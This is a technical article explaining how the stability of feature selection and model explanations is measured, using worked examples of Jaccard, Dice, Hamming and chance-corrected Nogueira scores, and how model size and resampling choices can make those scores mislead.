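# Stability of feature selection and explanations as the training set grows: how it is measured and when it misleads

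## What stability means for selected features and explanations

In machine learning, a feature selection method picks a few of many measured variables to use in predicting an outcome. The method is stable to the extent that it would pick the same variables from a different sample of the same population. Researchers estimate stability by running the method many times on altered versions of one dataset and comparing the selections. They do the same for explanations, meaning statements of which variables matter to a model.

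A breast cancer study illustrates how large the disagreement can be. Van 't Veer and colleagues had published a "signature" of the 70 genes whose activity in the tumour correlated most strongly with whether the cancer spread to distant organs within five years. In *Interpretation of microarray data in cancer*, Michiels, Koscielny and Hill (2007) reanalysed data from the same 97 patients. They drew 78 patients at random, listed the 50 genes most correlated with prognosis, and repeated this 500 times. Only 14 of the 70 published genes appeared in more than half of the lists. Ten genes outside the signature also did, and 564 different genes appeared at least once.

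Part of the shortfall arises because a list of 50 cannot hold 70 genes, but the other figures do not depend on that limit. Only 24 genes appeared in more than half the lists, so at least 26 of the 50 genes in each list were missing from half the lists or more. The patient groups were similar, since two such draws have about 63 of their 78 patients in common (78 × 78 / 97). Michiels and colleagues explain the result by the large number of genes that correlate with the outcome about equally well, so that exchanging a few patients changes their ranking. The published signature was still of some use. In two later groups of patients, it classed 93% and 90% of those who relapsed as high-risk, but only 53% and 42% of the others as low-risk. Michiels and colleagues believe many other combinations of genes would have done as well.

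### Features, sparse models and explanations

A feature is one measured input variable, such as a patient's age or the activity of one gene. The d features a method can choose from are the candidate features. The method learns from a training set of n examples, or rows, each containing the feature values and known outcome for one case. The selected set is the k features that the fitted model uses, and k is the model size. In the reanalysis above, n was 78 and k was 50. A model is sparse when k is small compared with d.

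Two sparse models will serve as examples throughout. The lasso is a linear model: it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. In the form that Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, use, it chooses the weights w that minimise

‖b − Aw‖₂ + c · Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where A is the table of feature values, b is the list of outcomes and c sets the strength of the penalty. (Most textbooks square the first term, which amounts to a different choice of c.) The first term is the prediction error on the training set and the second grows with the weights. A feature earns a place only if it reduces the error by more than its weight adds to the penalty. All other features get a weight of exactly zero and drop out.

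A decision tree is a series of tests on single features, such as whether a tumour is larger than two centimetres. Each result leads to another test or to a prediction. In *Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models*, Guidotti and Ruggieri (2018) count a feature as used by a tree if the tree tests it at least once, and as used by a linear model if its weight is non-zero. Trees are particularly sensitive to small changes in the training data. When two features divide the rows almost equally well, a few changed rows can decide which one the tree tests first, which changes the groups of rows that every later test works on.

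Such models provide their own explanation, either the list of non-zero weights or the path of tests that led to a decision. For a model too complex to read, an analyst may use a separate tool that scores the features, or fit a small tree or linear model that imitates the complex one. The explanation can be a set of features, a ranking, a list of weights or a group of rules.

### The definition and the basic procedure

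Kalousis, Prados and Hilario (2006), in *Stability of feature selection algorithms*, define stability as the robustness of a method's "feature preferences" to differences between training sets from the same distribution. These preferences can be weights, ranks or a subset of the features. Stability in this sense is a property of a method applied to a certain kind of data, not of a single result such as a published list of 70 genes.

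Since fresh samples are rarely to be had, the usual estimate makes do with the rows at hand:

1. Draw M resamples, that is, new training sets made from the rows of the original one.
2. Run the whole method on each resample. This includes any tuning, such as the choice of the lasso's penalty; an analyst who tunes once on the full data leaves the variation from that choice out of the score.
3. Compare the results for every pair of resamples, using a measure of similarity such as the proportion of features that two sets share.
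4. Average over all M(M − 1)/2 pairs.

Kalousis and colleagues split the rows into ten parts and left out one part at a time, which gave ten training sets and 45 pairwise comparisons. For each gene, Michiels and colleagues instead measured the selection frequency, which is the share of resamples in which the method selects a given feature. Selection frequency identifies the genes that are selected repeatedly, whereas the pairwise average describes how far whole lists agree.

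### Stability and its neighbours

Prediction stability is how often classifiers trained on different training sets predict the same class for new inputs. Kalousis and colleagues describe an older measure of it by Turney, which compares two such classifiers. Prediction stability can be high even when the selected feature sets hardly overlap. For example, if two genes always rise and fall together, the lasso may give its weight to one of them in one resample and to the other in the next without changing any prediction.

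Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, found such a gap when they refitted a wide range of methods, including the lasso and decision trees, on 100 random splits of public tabular datasets. The feature rankings were notably less stable than the predictions. Some of this gap may arise because the two kinds of stability are measured on different scales. Two classifiers that guess between two equally common classes agree half the time, while two random top-ten lists out of thousands of features share almost no features. Even so, one would expect rankings to be less stable than predictions wherever features are redundant.

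*Variation from random seeds.* Many methods use random numbers as they fit, so their output can change even when the data stay the same. Sparse autoencoders, for example, are networks that re-express the internal activity of a language model through a large dictionary of learned units, only a few of which are active at once. The literature calls these units features, although they are learned rather than measured as inputs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed and found that just 30% of the units recurred in one autoencoder with 131,000 units. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the units that fail to recur add little to the reconstruction of the model's activity and are concentrated in regions of the activity space that do recur. Different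 runs often seem to divide up the same region in different ways, so they may disagree less than the 30% figure suggests.

Explanation tools can also depend on a random seed. SHAP, a widely used tool, credits each feature with a share of a single prediction, and it relies on random sampling because the exact calculation takes too much computation. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran it twice on one loan refusal, with the model and the applicant unchanged, and the two lists of top three reasons had no feature in common. When they varied the model's training seed and the explainer's seed separately, the training seed generally mattered more on their smaller datasets and the explainer's seed more on the larger ones. An experiment that changes rows and seeds together cannot separate these effects from the effect of a new sample. For this reason, Victor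 (2026), in *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?*, measured agreement across seeds with the training set fixed, and across training sets with the seed fixed. The lasso has no seed to vary once its penalty is set.

*Accuracy.* A method that returned the same ten features whatever the data would be perfectly stable but might predict nothing. Gan and colleagues found almost no link between accuracy and the stability of feature rankings. Within most datasets, the more accurate methods were no more stable, and the slope relating the two was significant in only two datasets. In one of those, the slope was due to neural networks that were both inaccurate and unstable. Across datasets, each method's results varied so widely that the tests could have missed a moderate association. The evidence that accuracy cannot substitute for stability is therefore stronger than the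 evidence that the two are unrelated.

*Algorithmic stability.* Learning theory also uses "stability" for a property of the loss, the size of a model's prediction error. An algorithm is uniformly stable with bound β if, for every possible training set, removing any one example changes the loss at any point by at most β. Xu and colleagues proved that for the lasso, β is at least as large as a worst-case error that does not shrink as the training set grows. For ridge regression, which penalises squared weights and keeps nearly all features, β shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2012) proves the general theorem that no sparse algorithm is stable in this sense.

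The theorem does not prove that sparse models must select unstable sets. Uniform stability takes the worst case over all possible training sets, and the proof for the lasso constructs one in which every feature occurs twice. When one particular row is removed, the second copy of the features fits the remaining rows exactly as well as the first, and a lasso that switches to the second copy makes a large error on the missing row. A stability score is instead an average over resamples of one actual dataset. It also measures changes in the selected set, whereas uniform stability measures changes in the loss. Duplicate features can replace each other without affecting the loss, and the loss can change while the selected set stays the same, because the weights have changed.

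Although the theorem concerns prediction, it does not show that the lasso predicts poorly. *Leave-one-out cross-validation is risk consistent for lasso* (2012) notes that algorithmic stability is sufficient but not necessary for a method's error to approach the best attainable as data accumulate, and proves that the lasso achieves this under certain assumptions. *Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax* (2024) gives a worst-case definition of stability for selection itself, which does not involve loss. A procedure may return several models, and it counts as stable if, for every dataset of n rows, dropping a random row rarely leaves the old and new selections with no model in common.

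### Reasons for wanting stability

Kalousis and colleagues studied stability because biomedical researchers spend considerable time and laboratory work on the features an analysis selects, and have less confidence in a list that changes radically when the data change slightly. A gene that drops out when about 15 of 78 patients change is a poor starting point for an experiment. Gan and colleagues add a practical reason. Researchers can rarely check an explanation against the true one, because the true one is rarely known, but they can test whether the explanation changes much under a small disturbance.

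Oversight raises a similar problem when an outside body uses a simple model to examine how decisions are made. If a tree fitted to slightly different records gives different reasons for the same decisions, the examiner has learned as much about the sample as about the decision process. Guidotti and Ruggieri, who consider models built for this purpose, recommend a "stability impact assessment" before anyone deploys one. The loan applicant in the SHAP example faces the same problem on a smaller scale, with two sets of advice on what to change before applying again.

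The concern now extends to language models. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied methods that look for a "circuit", a small part of the network responsible for a certain behaviour. They kept the language model fixed, resampled the example inputs 100 times and repeated the search each time. They found that small changes in the inputs or search settings led to very different circuits, and they argue that researchers should routinely report stability.

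These reasons all concern the claim that particular features matter. They are weaker when only the predictions count, as with the breast cancer signature, which was unstable but still usable. Agreement among resamples is also a limited safeguard, because any bias in how the original rows were collected carries over to every resample. If a hospital recorded only its severe cases, a method may select the same misleading features every time.

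### Three influences on a score

The same method can receive quite different stability scores on the same problem, depending on the model size, the resampling scheme and the training set size. Model size matters because large feature sets overlap by chance. Two random halves of the candidate features, for example, share half their members on average. Kalousis and colleagues plotted a random selector alongside the real methods for this reason. The resampling scheme determines how many rows two training sets share, and the more they share, the less room there is for disagreement. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share eight ninths of their rows, compared with about four fifths in the breast cancer reanalysis.

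Training set size can itself affect stability. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* by varying the amount of data while keeping the dictionary size and number of training steps fixed. In one autoencoder, the share of units that closely matched those of a reference trained on 500 million tokens (pieces of text) rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, although reconstruction quality was near the reference almost from the start. Ordinary feature selection seldom allows such a clean comparison. For example, a decision tree that receives more rows can make more splits and test more features, so its stability score may rise with n only because k has also risen.

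## How agreement between selected feature sets is scored

Depending on the formula, a stability score can rise because a method has become more consistent or only because its models include more features. In *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018) found 15 formulas in the literature and proposed another, which recent benchmarks use. All of these formulas require only the M feature sets that a method selects on M resamples.

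To compare them, suppose a method chooses from d = 10 candidate features, and on M = 5 resamples it selects {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2, 5} and {1, 3, 4}. The model size k is always 3.

### Overlap between two sets

Let r be the number of features that two sets share, and let k₁ and k₂ be the sizes of the sets. The three simplest measures are:

- Jaccard = r / (k₁ + k₂ − r), the shared features as a proportion of all features in either set.
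- Dice = 2r / (k₁ + k₂), the shared features divided by the average set size.
- Hamming = 1 − (k₁ + k₂ − 2r) / d, the proportion of all candidate features on which the two sets agree, either because both contain the feature or because neither does.

For a single pair of sets, Jaccard and Dice can each be computed from the other, since Jaccard = Dice / (2 − Dice). Two indices are closely related to Dice. The Ochiai index divides r, the number of shared features, by the geometric mean of the two set sizes, and the percentage of overlapping genes divides r by the size of one set. When all sets have the same size k, Dice, Ochiai and the percentage of overlapping genes all equal r / k.

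Unlike Jaccard and Dice, Hamming similarity counts features that neither set contains as agreement. If two lists each contain 50 of 5,000 candidate genes and share none, Jaccard and Dice are both 0, but Hamming similarity is 0.98 because both lists leave out the same 4,900 genes.

The stability score is the average agreement between selected sets over all M(M − 1)/2 pairs of resamples, or ten pairs in the example. The two identical sets share three features, {1, 2, 5} and {1, 3, 4} share only feature 1, and the other eight pairs share two features each. The mean overlap is (3 + 1 + 8 × 2) / 10 = 2.

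| Measure | 3 shared (one pair) | 2 shared (eight pairs) | 1 shared (one pair) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Dice | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Hamming | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The same five sets score from 0.52 to 0.80 depending on how agreement is measured, and these scores mean little unless we know what random selection would have scored.

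### The selection matrix

Another way to record the results is a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each resample and a column for each candidate feature. A 1 means the method selected the feature on that resample. The mean of a column is the feature's selection frequency, p.

| Resample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
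| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Frequency p | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Variance s² | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row gives each feature's selection variance, s² = M/(M − 1) × p(1 − p). The factor M/(M − 1) is the usual correction for estimating a variance from a sample. The variance is zero for features the method always or never selects, and largest for features it selects half the time.

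Nogueira and colleagues proved that these variances determine the mean overlap:

mean overlap = k̄ − Σ s²

where k̄ is the mean model size and the sum runs over all candidate features. The proof is a matter of counting pairs. A feature with frequency p appears in Mp of the sets, so Mp(Mp − 1)/2 pairs share it. Dividing by the total number of pairs gives p(Mp − 1)/(M − 1), which is the feature's contribution to the mean overlap. A little algebra turns this into p − s². Summing over features gives the theorem, because the frequencies add up to k̄. In the example the variances add up to 1.0, and 3 − 1.0 = 2, the same mean overlap as before.

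The selection frequencies alone therefore give the average overlap between pairs. Computing it this way takes time proportional to M, the number of feature sets, rather than the M² needed to compare every pair.

Selection frequencies don't show which features are selected together. Suppose one method returns {1, 2}, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {3, 4}, and another returns {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Both methods select each feature half the time, and the mean overlap between pairs of sets is 2/3 of a feature for both. But the first method returns only two distinct sets, while the second returns four. To find out whether a few alternative models recur, an analyst has to look at the rows of the matrix.

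### Five requirements for a stability score

Nogueira and colleagues drew up five properties that a stability score should have and checked each of the 15 measures against them.

1. *Fully defined.* The score must exist for any collection of sets, including sets of different sizes. A well-known index by Ludmila Kuncheva fails here, because it requires every set to have the same size. The lasso usually returns sets of varying size.
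2. *Strictly monotone.* The score must rise whenever the selection variances fall. Goh and Wong proposed the average selection frequency over all candidate features, which is simply k̄/d. In the example it is 0.3, and it would still be 0.3 if the five sets had been identical or completely random.
3. *Bounded.* The limits of the score must not depend on the number of candidate features or on the model size. Wald's measure has no fixed lower limit. If half of a large number of resamples select every feature but the last, and the other half select only the last, the score is about 1 − d/2. With 100 candidate features that is −49.
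4. *Maximal only for identical sets.* The score must reach its maximum when all sets are the same, and at no other time. Wald's measure also reaches its maximum of 1 when half the sets are {1, …, k} and the other half lack feature k. Lustgarten's measure has the opposite fault, and gives five identical sets of three features out of ten only 0.70.
5. *Corrected for chance.* Random selection must have the same expected score whatever the set sizes, and by convention that score is 0. Dice fails, because two random sets of size k have an expected Dice index of k/d.

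None of the 15 measures has all five properties. According to Nogueira and colleagues, Jaccard, Dice, Hamming and two related measures lack only the correction for chance. Four later measures of pairwise similarity added the correction, but each lacks at least one of the other four properties.

Monotonicity is the most debatable item on the list. Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge that it defines what stability is, and they do not rule out a measure for lacking it. Křížek's measure lacks it. This measure is the entropy of the selected sets, which is low when the same whole sets recur. It is 1 bit for the method that alternates between {1, 2} and {3, 4} and 2 bits for the method with four different answers, so it distinguishes the two methods, which the frequencies do not. It is not monotonic because it ignores partial overlap. Alternating between {1, 3} and {3, 4} also gives 1 bit, although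 those sets share feature 3.

It is also doubtful that the average Jaccard index is a monotone measure. The index does rise with the overlap of any single pair, which is what Nogueira and colleagues' proof uses, but the average over pairs can fall when the mean overlap rises. The sets {1, 2}, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {3, 4} have a mean overlap of 0.67 and an average Jaccard index of 0.33. For {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {1, 4}, no feature has a higher selection variance than before and the mean overlap rises to 0.83, but the average Jaccard index falls to 0.28. Two sets of size 2 that share one feature have a Jaccard index of only 1/3, so the five such pairs in the second group add less to the average than the two identical pairs in the first.

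### Correcting for chance

The correction for chance goes back to Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* (2007), who studied a method that adds one feature at a time and may take a different path on each run. Kuncheva's index has the general form

(observed overlap − expected overlap) / (maximum overlap − expected overlap)

To find the expected overlap, hold one set of k features fixed and draw another set of k at random from the d candidates. Each member of the new set has a probability k/d of belonging to the fixed one, so the expected overlap is k × k/d = k²/d. The maximum is k. The index for a pair is therefore

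(r − k²/d) / (k − k²/d)

Two sets of three features chosen at random from ten share 0.9 features on average. A pair that shares two features scores (2 − 0.9) / (3 − 0.9) = 0.52, and a pair that shares one scores 0.05, because one is close to the overlap expected by chance. The index averages 0.52 over the ten pairs in the example.

The Nogueira score follows in two steps. Because Kuncheva's index is linear in r, its average over pairs depends only on the mean overlap, which the theorem gives as k − Σ s². Putting that in place of r and simplifying leaves 1 − Σ s² / (k(1 − k/d)). The remaining step is to replace the fixed size k with the mean size k̄, so that the formula also covers sets of different sizes:

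Nogueira score = 1 − Σ s² / (k̄(1 − k̄/d))

The denominator is the variance expected under random selection. If a method picked features at random, each would have a selection probability of k̄/d and a variance of (k̄/d)(1 − k̄/d). Over d features, these variances add up to k̄(1 − k̄/d). The score is thus one minus the ratio of the observed variance to the variance under random selection. In the example it is 1 − 1.0/2.1 = 0.52, so the selections vary about half as much as random ones would.

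When all sets have the same size, the score equals Kuncheva's index. The score's maximum is 1 and its minimum is −1/(M − 1), where M is the number of resamples, so it can be clearly negative only when M is small. The minimum is −0.25 for five resamples and close to 0 for a hundred.

Nogueira and colleagues present the correction as exact, but it is slightly off when the sets differ in size. For example, if one random set has one feature and another has two, both drawn from three candidates, the average score is −0.11 instead of 0. The score is 0.33 when the larger set contains the smaller, which happens two times in three, and −1 otherwise. The discrepancy shrinks in proportion to 1/M, where M is the number of resamples, so it hardly matters with the usual number. Schäfer, Matus and colleagues (2026), in *SelectArena*, a benchmark of feature selection methods, more carefully state that random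 selections score 0 asymptotically.

In the five-set example, the Jaccard index is also 0.52, but this is a coincidence. Random sets of three features out of ten have an average Jaccard index of 0.20, so correcting for chance lowers it to (0.52 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.40. The chance levels for Dice and Hamming are 0.30 and 0.58, and after correction both equal the Nogueira score of 0.52. They match because, when all sets have the same size, Dice and Hamming are linear in the overlap, while Jaccard is not. When set sizes differ, even the uncorrected Jaccard index can differ from the Nogueira score. The manual for *stabm*, an R package of stability measures, uses the sets {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7} out of ten features, which have a Jaccard score of 0.56 and a Nogueira score of 0.46.

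Once the selection matrix exists, the score can be computed in one line of code, as Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown show in *How to Measure the Stability of Feature Selection*, a web page with a free calculator. The variance has to use M − 1 in its denominator, but some software divides by M by default. With five resamples, dividing by M would raise the example's score from 0.52 to 0.62.

### Resamples as raters

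Statisticians had met the same problem long before, in studies of whether doctors agree on diagnoses. Fleiss' kappa, which dates from 1971, measures the agreement of M raters who each assign d patients to categories. It is

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where P is the proportion of agreeing pairs of raters, averaged over patients, and Pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance. To apply it to feature selection, treat each resample as a rater, each candidate feature as a patient, and "selected" and "not selected" as the two categories.

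In the example, two resamples agree about a feature 80% of the time on average, which is the Hamming score from above. Each resample selects 30% of the features and rejects 70%, so chance agreement is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52. Nogueira and colleagues proved that with two categories, Fleiss' kappa and their score are identical.

Results about kappa therefore also apply to agreement between feature sets. The most useful is Gwet's (2008) formula for how much kappa varies from one sample of raters to another.

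### Confidence intervals and comparisons

A score from M resamples estimates the value that the same procedure would approach with an unlimited number of them. The interval around it comes from asking how typical each resample is. When all sets have the same size, the calculation is short:

1. For each resample, add up the selection frequencies of the features it selected. In the example the totals are 2.4, 2.4, 2.2, 2.0 and 2.0. Resamples A and B have the highest totals because they chose the most popular features.
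2. Divide each total by k(1 − k/d), which is 2.1 here, to get a value cᵢ for each resample.
3. Estimate the variance of the score as v = (4/M²) Σ (cᵢ − c̄)², where c̄ is the mean of these values. In the example v is 0.0058.
4. The 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96√v.

When the sets differ in size, cᵢ has extra terms for the size of each set. The interval for the example runs from 0.37 to 0.67. The method assumes that the score is roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful with only five resamples, so these limits only illustrate the arithmetic. The interval's width is proportional to 1/√M, so with 100 resamples and a similar spread, the margin would be about 0.03 on either side instead of 0.15.

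Nogueira and colleagues checked the intervals by simulating selections from 100 features. They set the selection probabilities, so they knew the true score. They repeated this 10,000 times with M = 100. The nominal 95% interval contained the true score in 94.3% of the repeats when that score was 0.8, 93.8% when it was 0.5 and 94.0% when it was 0.3. The intervals are slightly too narrow, but not enough to matter in practice. However, the simulated rows were independent draws, and the interval covers only the error from using a limited number of resamples, not the error from having a single original dataset.

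The same variance provides a test of whether two methods have different stability on one dataset:

T = (score₂ − score₁) / √(v₁ + v₂)

If the true scores are equal, T has approximately a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. In a simulation with true scores of 0.80 and 0.75 and M = 1,000 resamples, the median of T was −3.8, and the test would nearly always have detected the difference. Since the size of T grows with the square root of M, the median for 100 resamples would be only about −1.2, and the test would usually miss the same difference.

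Adding v₁ and v₂ is correct when the resamples for the two methods are drawn separately, as they were in the simulation. But analysts often run both methods on the same resamples, and an unusual resample may then shift both scores in the same direction. In that case the sum overstates the variance of the difference, and the test rejects too rarely.

Nogueira and colleagues applied the test to real data, comparing the lasso with stability selection, which runs the lasso on many random halves of the data and keeps the features that recur. Stability selection scored higher on all four datasets under every setting they tried. On two of the datasets, however, the intervals under some settings were so wide, even with 100 resamples, that the difference was not significant.

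### Labels and the choice of measure

Nogueira and colleagues also adopted a scale for interpreting the score from a textbook by Fleiss and colleagues on agreement between raters. Scores below 0.40 are "poor", those from 0.40 to 0.75 are "intermediate to good", and those above 0.75 are "excellent". These boundaries are a convention and were not based on how useful or reproducible a set of features is. Schäfer and colleagues nevertheless use them in their comparison of 15 methods on 71 datasets, with 25 resamples for each score. The labels can also make a score seem more precise than it is. In the five-set example, the interval includes both "poor" and "intermediate to good" scores.

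A cut-off for the index means more when it is based on outcomes and corresponds to a decision. Kuncheva ran feature selection ten times on each of ten datasets and compared two ways of choosing a final set. One combined the rankings from all ten runs, and the other kept the single run with the lowest validation error. Combining the rankings generally worked better when the index was at least 0.5, and keeping the single run generally worked better when it was lower. This held for eight of the ten datasets in each of two settings. Kuncheva describes the experiment as exploratory and warns against generalising from it.

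With so many measures available, researchers can pick the one that gives the result they want. Boulesteix and Slawski (2009), in *Stability and aggregation of ranked gene lists*, raised this problem for the statistics used to rank genes. They ranked 12,265 genes from a leukaemia study by five common statistics, and only one gene appeared in all five top-ten lists. A researcher whose favourite gene ranks badly can therefore try another statistic. Boulesteix and Slawski argue that choosing the statistic after seeing the results "should be banned", because it makes findings look stronger than they are.

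Nogueira and colleagues also warn against choosing a stability measure because it makes a method look most stable. Jiang, Haiminen and colleagues (2020) repeat this warning in *Utilizing stability criteria in choosing feature selection methods yields reproducible results*. They choose the Nogueira score for their study of gut and other microbes on the grounds that it alone has all five properties. Selective reporting is still possible, since *stabm* now offers 20 measures. In the five-set example, an analyst could correctly report a Hamming score of 0.80, although the Nogueira score is 0.52.

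Papers still use different scores. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026), which treats an AI benchmark's questions as features and looks for a small subset that can stand in for the whole, reports both the Nogueira and Hamming scores. *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes* (2026), on predicting opioid use disorder from electronic health records, uses the plain Jaccard index. For lists of 100 codes, its most stable method scored 0.98 and the elastic net, a relative of the lasso, scored 0.69. Not correcting for chance matters little here, because both methods chose the same number of codes from the same candidates and so had the same chance level. It would matter if one method had selected 100 codes and the other 300.

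When all selected sets have the same size k, and a paper reports both k and the total number of features d, a reader can convert an average Dice index into the Nogueira score by computing (Dice − k/d) / (1 − k/d). An average Jaccard index cannot be converted this way, because collections of sets with the same mean overlap can have different Jaccard averages. In that case, the reader needs each feature's selection frequency to compute the Nogueira score.

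## How the number of features in a model changes its score

Large feature sets overlap more than small ones, even when a method picks its features at random. Two random sets of k features out of d candidates share k²/d features on average, so their expected Dice index is k/d. With ten candidates, the expected index is 0.2 when k is 2 and 0.8 when k is 8.

Some of this overlap is unavoidable. Two sets of eight features chosen from ten must share at least six, because only two features lie outside each set. Their Dice index therefore cannot be below 0.75, however erratic the selection method. In general, two sets of k features chosen from d share at least 2k − d.

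Hamming similarity also counts the features that both sets leave out, so random sets score higher when they are small or large than when they are medium-sized. Its expected value for random sets is 1 − 2(k/d)(1 − k/d). With d = 10, this is 0.68 at k = 2, 0.50 at k = 5 and 0.68 at k = 8. Kuncheva checked these patterns on ten random orderings of the features. The Jaccard index was highest for large sets, Hamming similarity was highest for both small and large sets, and the chance-corrected index stayed near zero at every size.

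A second example from Kuncheva has two invented rankings of ten features, as two runs of a selection method might produce them:

- 9, 7, 2, 1, 3, 10, 8, 4, 5, 6
- 3, 7, 9, 10, 2, 4, 8, 6, 1, 5

Cutting both lists after the first k features gives these scores:

| k | Shared features | Jaccard | Hamming | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.80 | −0.11 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
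| 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.11 |

The Jaccard index rises from k = 4 onwards and is highest at k = 9. The corrected score, however, is slightly below zero at k = 9, because each set omits one feature and the two sets omit different ones. It is also slightly below zero at k = 1, because the two rankings begin with different features.

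The corrected score is the same whether we compute it from the selected features or the omitted ones, because swapping the two in every set changes neither the selection variances nor the variance expected by chance, k(1 − k/d). For a method that keeps nine features out of ten, the score therefore measures how consistently it drops the same one.

### A reversal between two methods

Chance overlap can change which of two methods looks more stable. Suppose both choose from 20 features. One selects four on each resample, and any two of its sets share three on average. The other selects 16, and any two of its sets share 13.2 on average.

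| | Four features | Sixteen features |
|---|---|---|
| Mean overlap | 3 | 13.2 |
| Dice | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Overlap expected by chance | 0.8 | 12.8 |
| Nogueira score | (3 − 0.8) / (4 − 0.8) = 0.69 | (13.2 − 12.8) / (16 − 12.8) = 0.13 |

The larger models are more stable by the Dice index, but their selections are hardly more consistent than random ones. Each set of 16 features omits four, and two of these omitted groups share only 1.2 features on average, compared with 0.8 expected by chance.

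Bommert, Rahnenführer and Lang (2017), in *A Multicriteria Approach to Find Predictive and Sparse Models*, found the same pattern in three gene-expression datasets with 10,000 or more features each. On each dataset, they combined three filters, which score features one by one or in sequence, with four classifiers, and tried 1,000 random settings of each combination. They measured the stability of each of the resulting 12,000 configurations over ten cross-validation folds.

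For small models, nearly all the stability measures ranked the configurations alike. This is expected, because two random sets of 50 features out of 10,000 have an expected Dice index of only 0.005, so correcting for chance changes almost nothing. For large models, the measures diverged. Jaccard, Dice and the other uncorrected measures rose with model size, while the corrected ones gave much lower scores. The uncorrected measures agreed so closely that the choice among them hardly mattered.

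### Tuning for accuracy, stability and size

The choice of score matters when an analyst uses it to pick a model. Bommert and colleagues split each dataset in half, chose configurations on one half and tested them on the other. They kept every configuration whose error rate was within five percentage points of the lowest. Among these they looked for the Pareto-optimal ones, where no alternative was better in stability or model size without being worse in the other.

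In the data on breast and ovarian tumours, 20 very large configurations were Pareto-optimal when stability was measured with the Jaccard index. Their models used more than 8,800 of the 10,935 features on average. No large models were Pareto-optimal under the three other measures tested, all of which correct for chance or penalise size.

In two datasets, the small, stable configurations were as accurate on the test half as the configurations with the lowest training error. In the third, they were slightly less accurate. In the breast and ovarian data, the configurations chosen for accuracy alone had made no errors on the first half, but they lost this advantage on the second. Bommert (2020), in *Integration of feature selection stability in model fitting*, likewise reports that tuning on all three criteria gave more stable selections of fewer features and less overfitting, with little loss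 of accuracy.

In the colon and kidney tumour data, 67 configurations tied as the best. Each selected just one gene, which stayed the same across all ten folds, but the gene was SLC44A1 in 57 configurations, EPCAM in nine and CANT1 in one. An analyst who reported only one configuration would have seen perfect stability and no sign that other genes did nearly as well. The selections were also less stable on the second half of the data. Some decline is likely after picking the highest of 12,000 scores, because the highest scores are partly due to luck.

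### Models that keep every feature

When k equals d, every set contains all the candidates. The Jaccard, Dice and Hamming scores are all 1, although the method has not excluded any features. The Nogueira score is undefined, because both the observed variance and the variance expected by chance are zero.

There is also no obvious score to assign when a method keeps every feature. Of two methods that each keep 19 of 20 features, one that always drops the same feature scores 1, while one that drops a feature at random has an expected score of about 0. Kuncheva suggests 0 "for completeness" and considers the case uninteresting. Bommert and colleagues recommend an uncorrected measure, preferably Jaccard, for applications that may need most or all of the features. However, an uncorrected score for such large sets mainly reflects model size. Two sets that each contain 90% of the candidates have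 a Dice index of at least 0.89, however the features are chosen. Reporting that the method keeps nearly every feature and listing the ones it drops would be more informative.

The undefined case affects Guidotti and Ruggieri's comparison of trees, rules and linear models. They used ten public datasets with 208 to 581,012 rows and 14 to 166 features. They ran ten-fold cross-validation five times, which gave 50 training sets per dataset. They fitted two decision-tree algorithms, two rule learners and three linear models (ordinary regression, ridge regression and the lasso) on each training set. They also repeated the fits after three kinds of feature selection and three ways of balancing the classes.

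Their main score was the Pearson correlation between two lists of zeros and ones that mark which features each model uses. Nogueira and Brown (2016) had recommended this correlation in *Measuring the Stability of Feature Selection* because they found it had all the properties they required. When both models use the same number of features, it is identical to Kuncheva's index, so it corrects for chance.

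The linear models ranked as most stable. On the largest two-class dataset, which came from a census, their correlation was always close to 1. Decision trees, and models fitted after class balancing, ranked lowest. The order was roughly reversed for F1, with trees and rules doing best and linear models worst. F1 is an accuracy measure that falls when a classifier misses members of a class or assigns other cases to it. Guidotti and Ruggieri conclude that stability and accuracy are "contrasting objectives" for these models.

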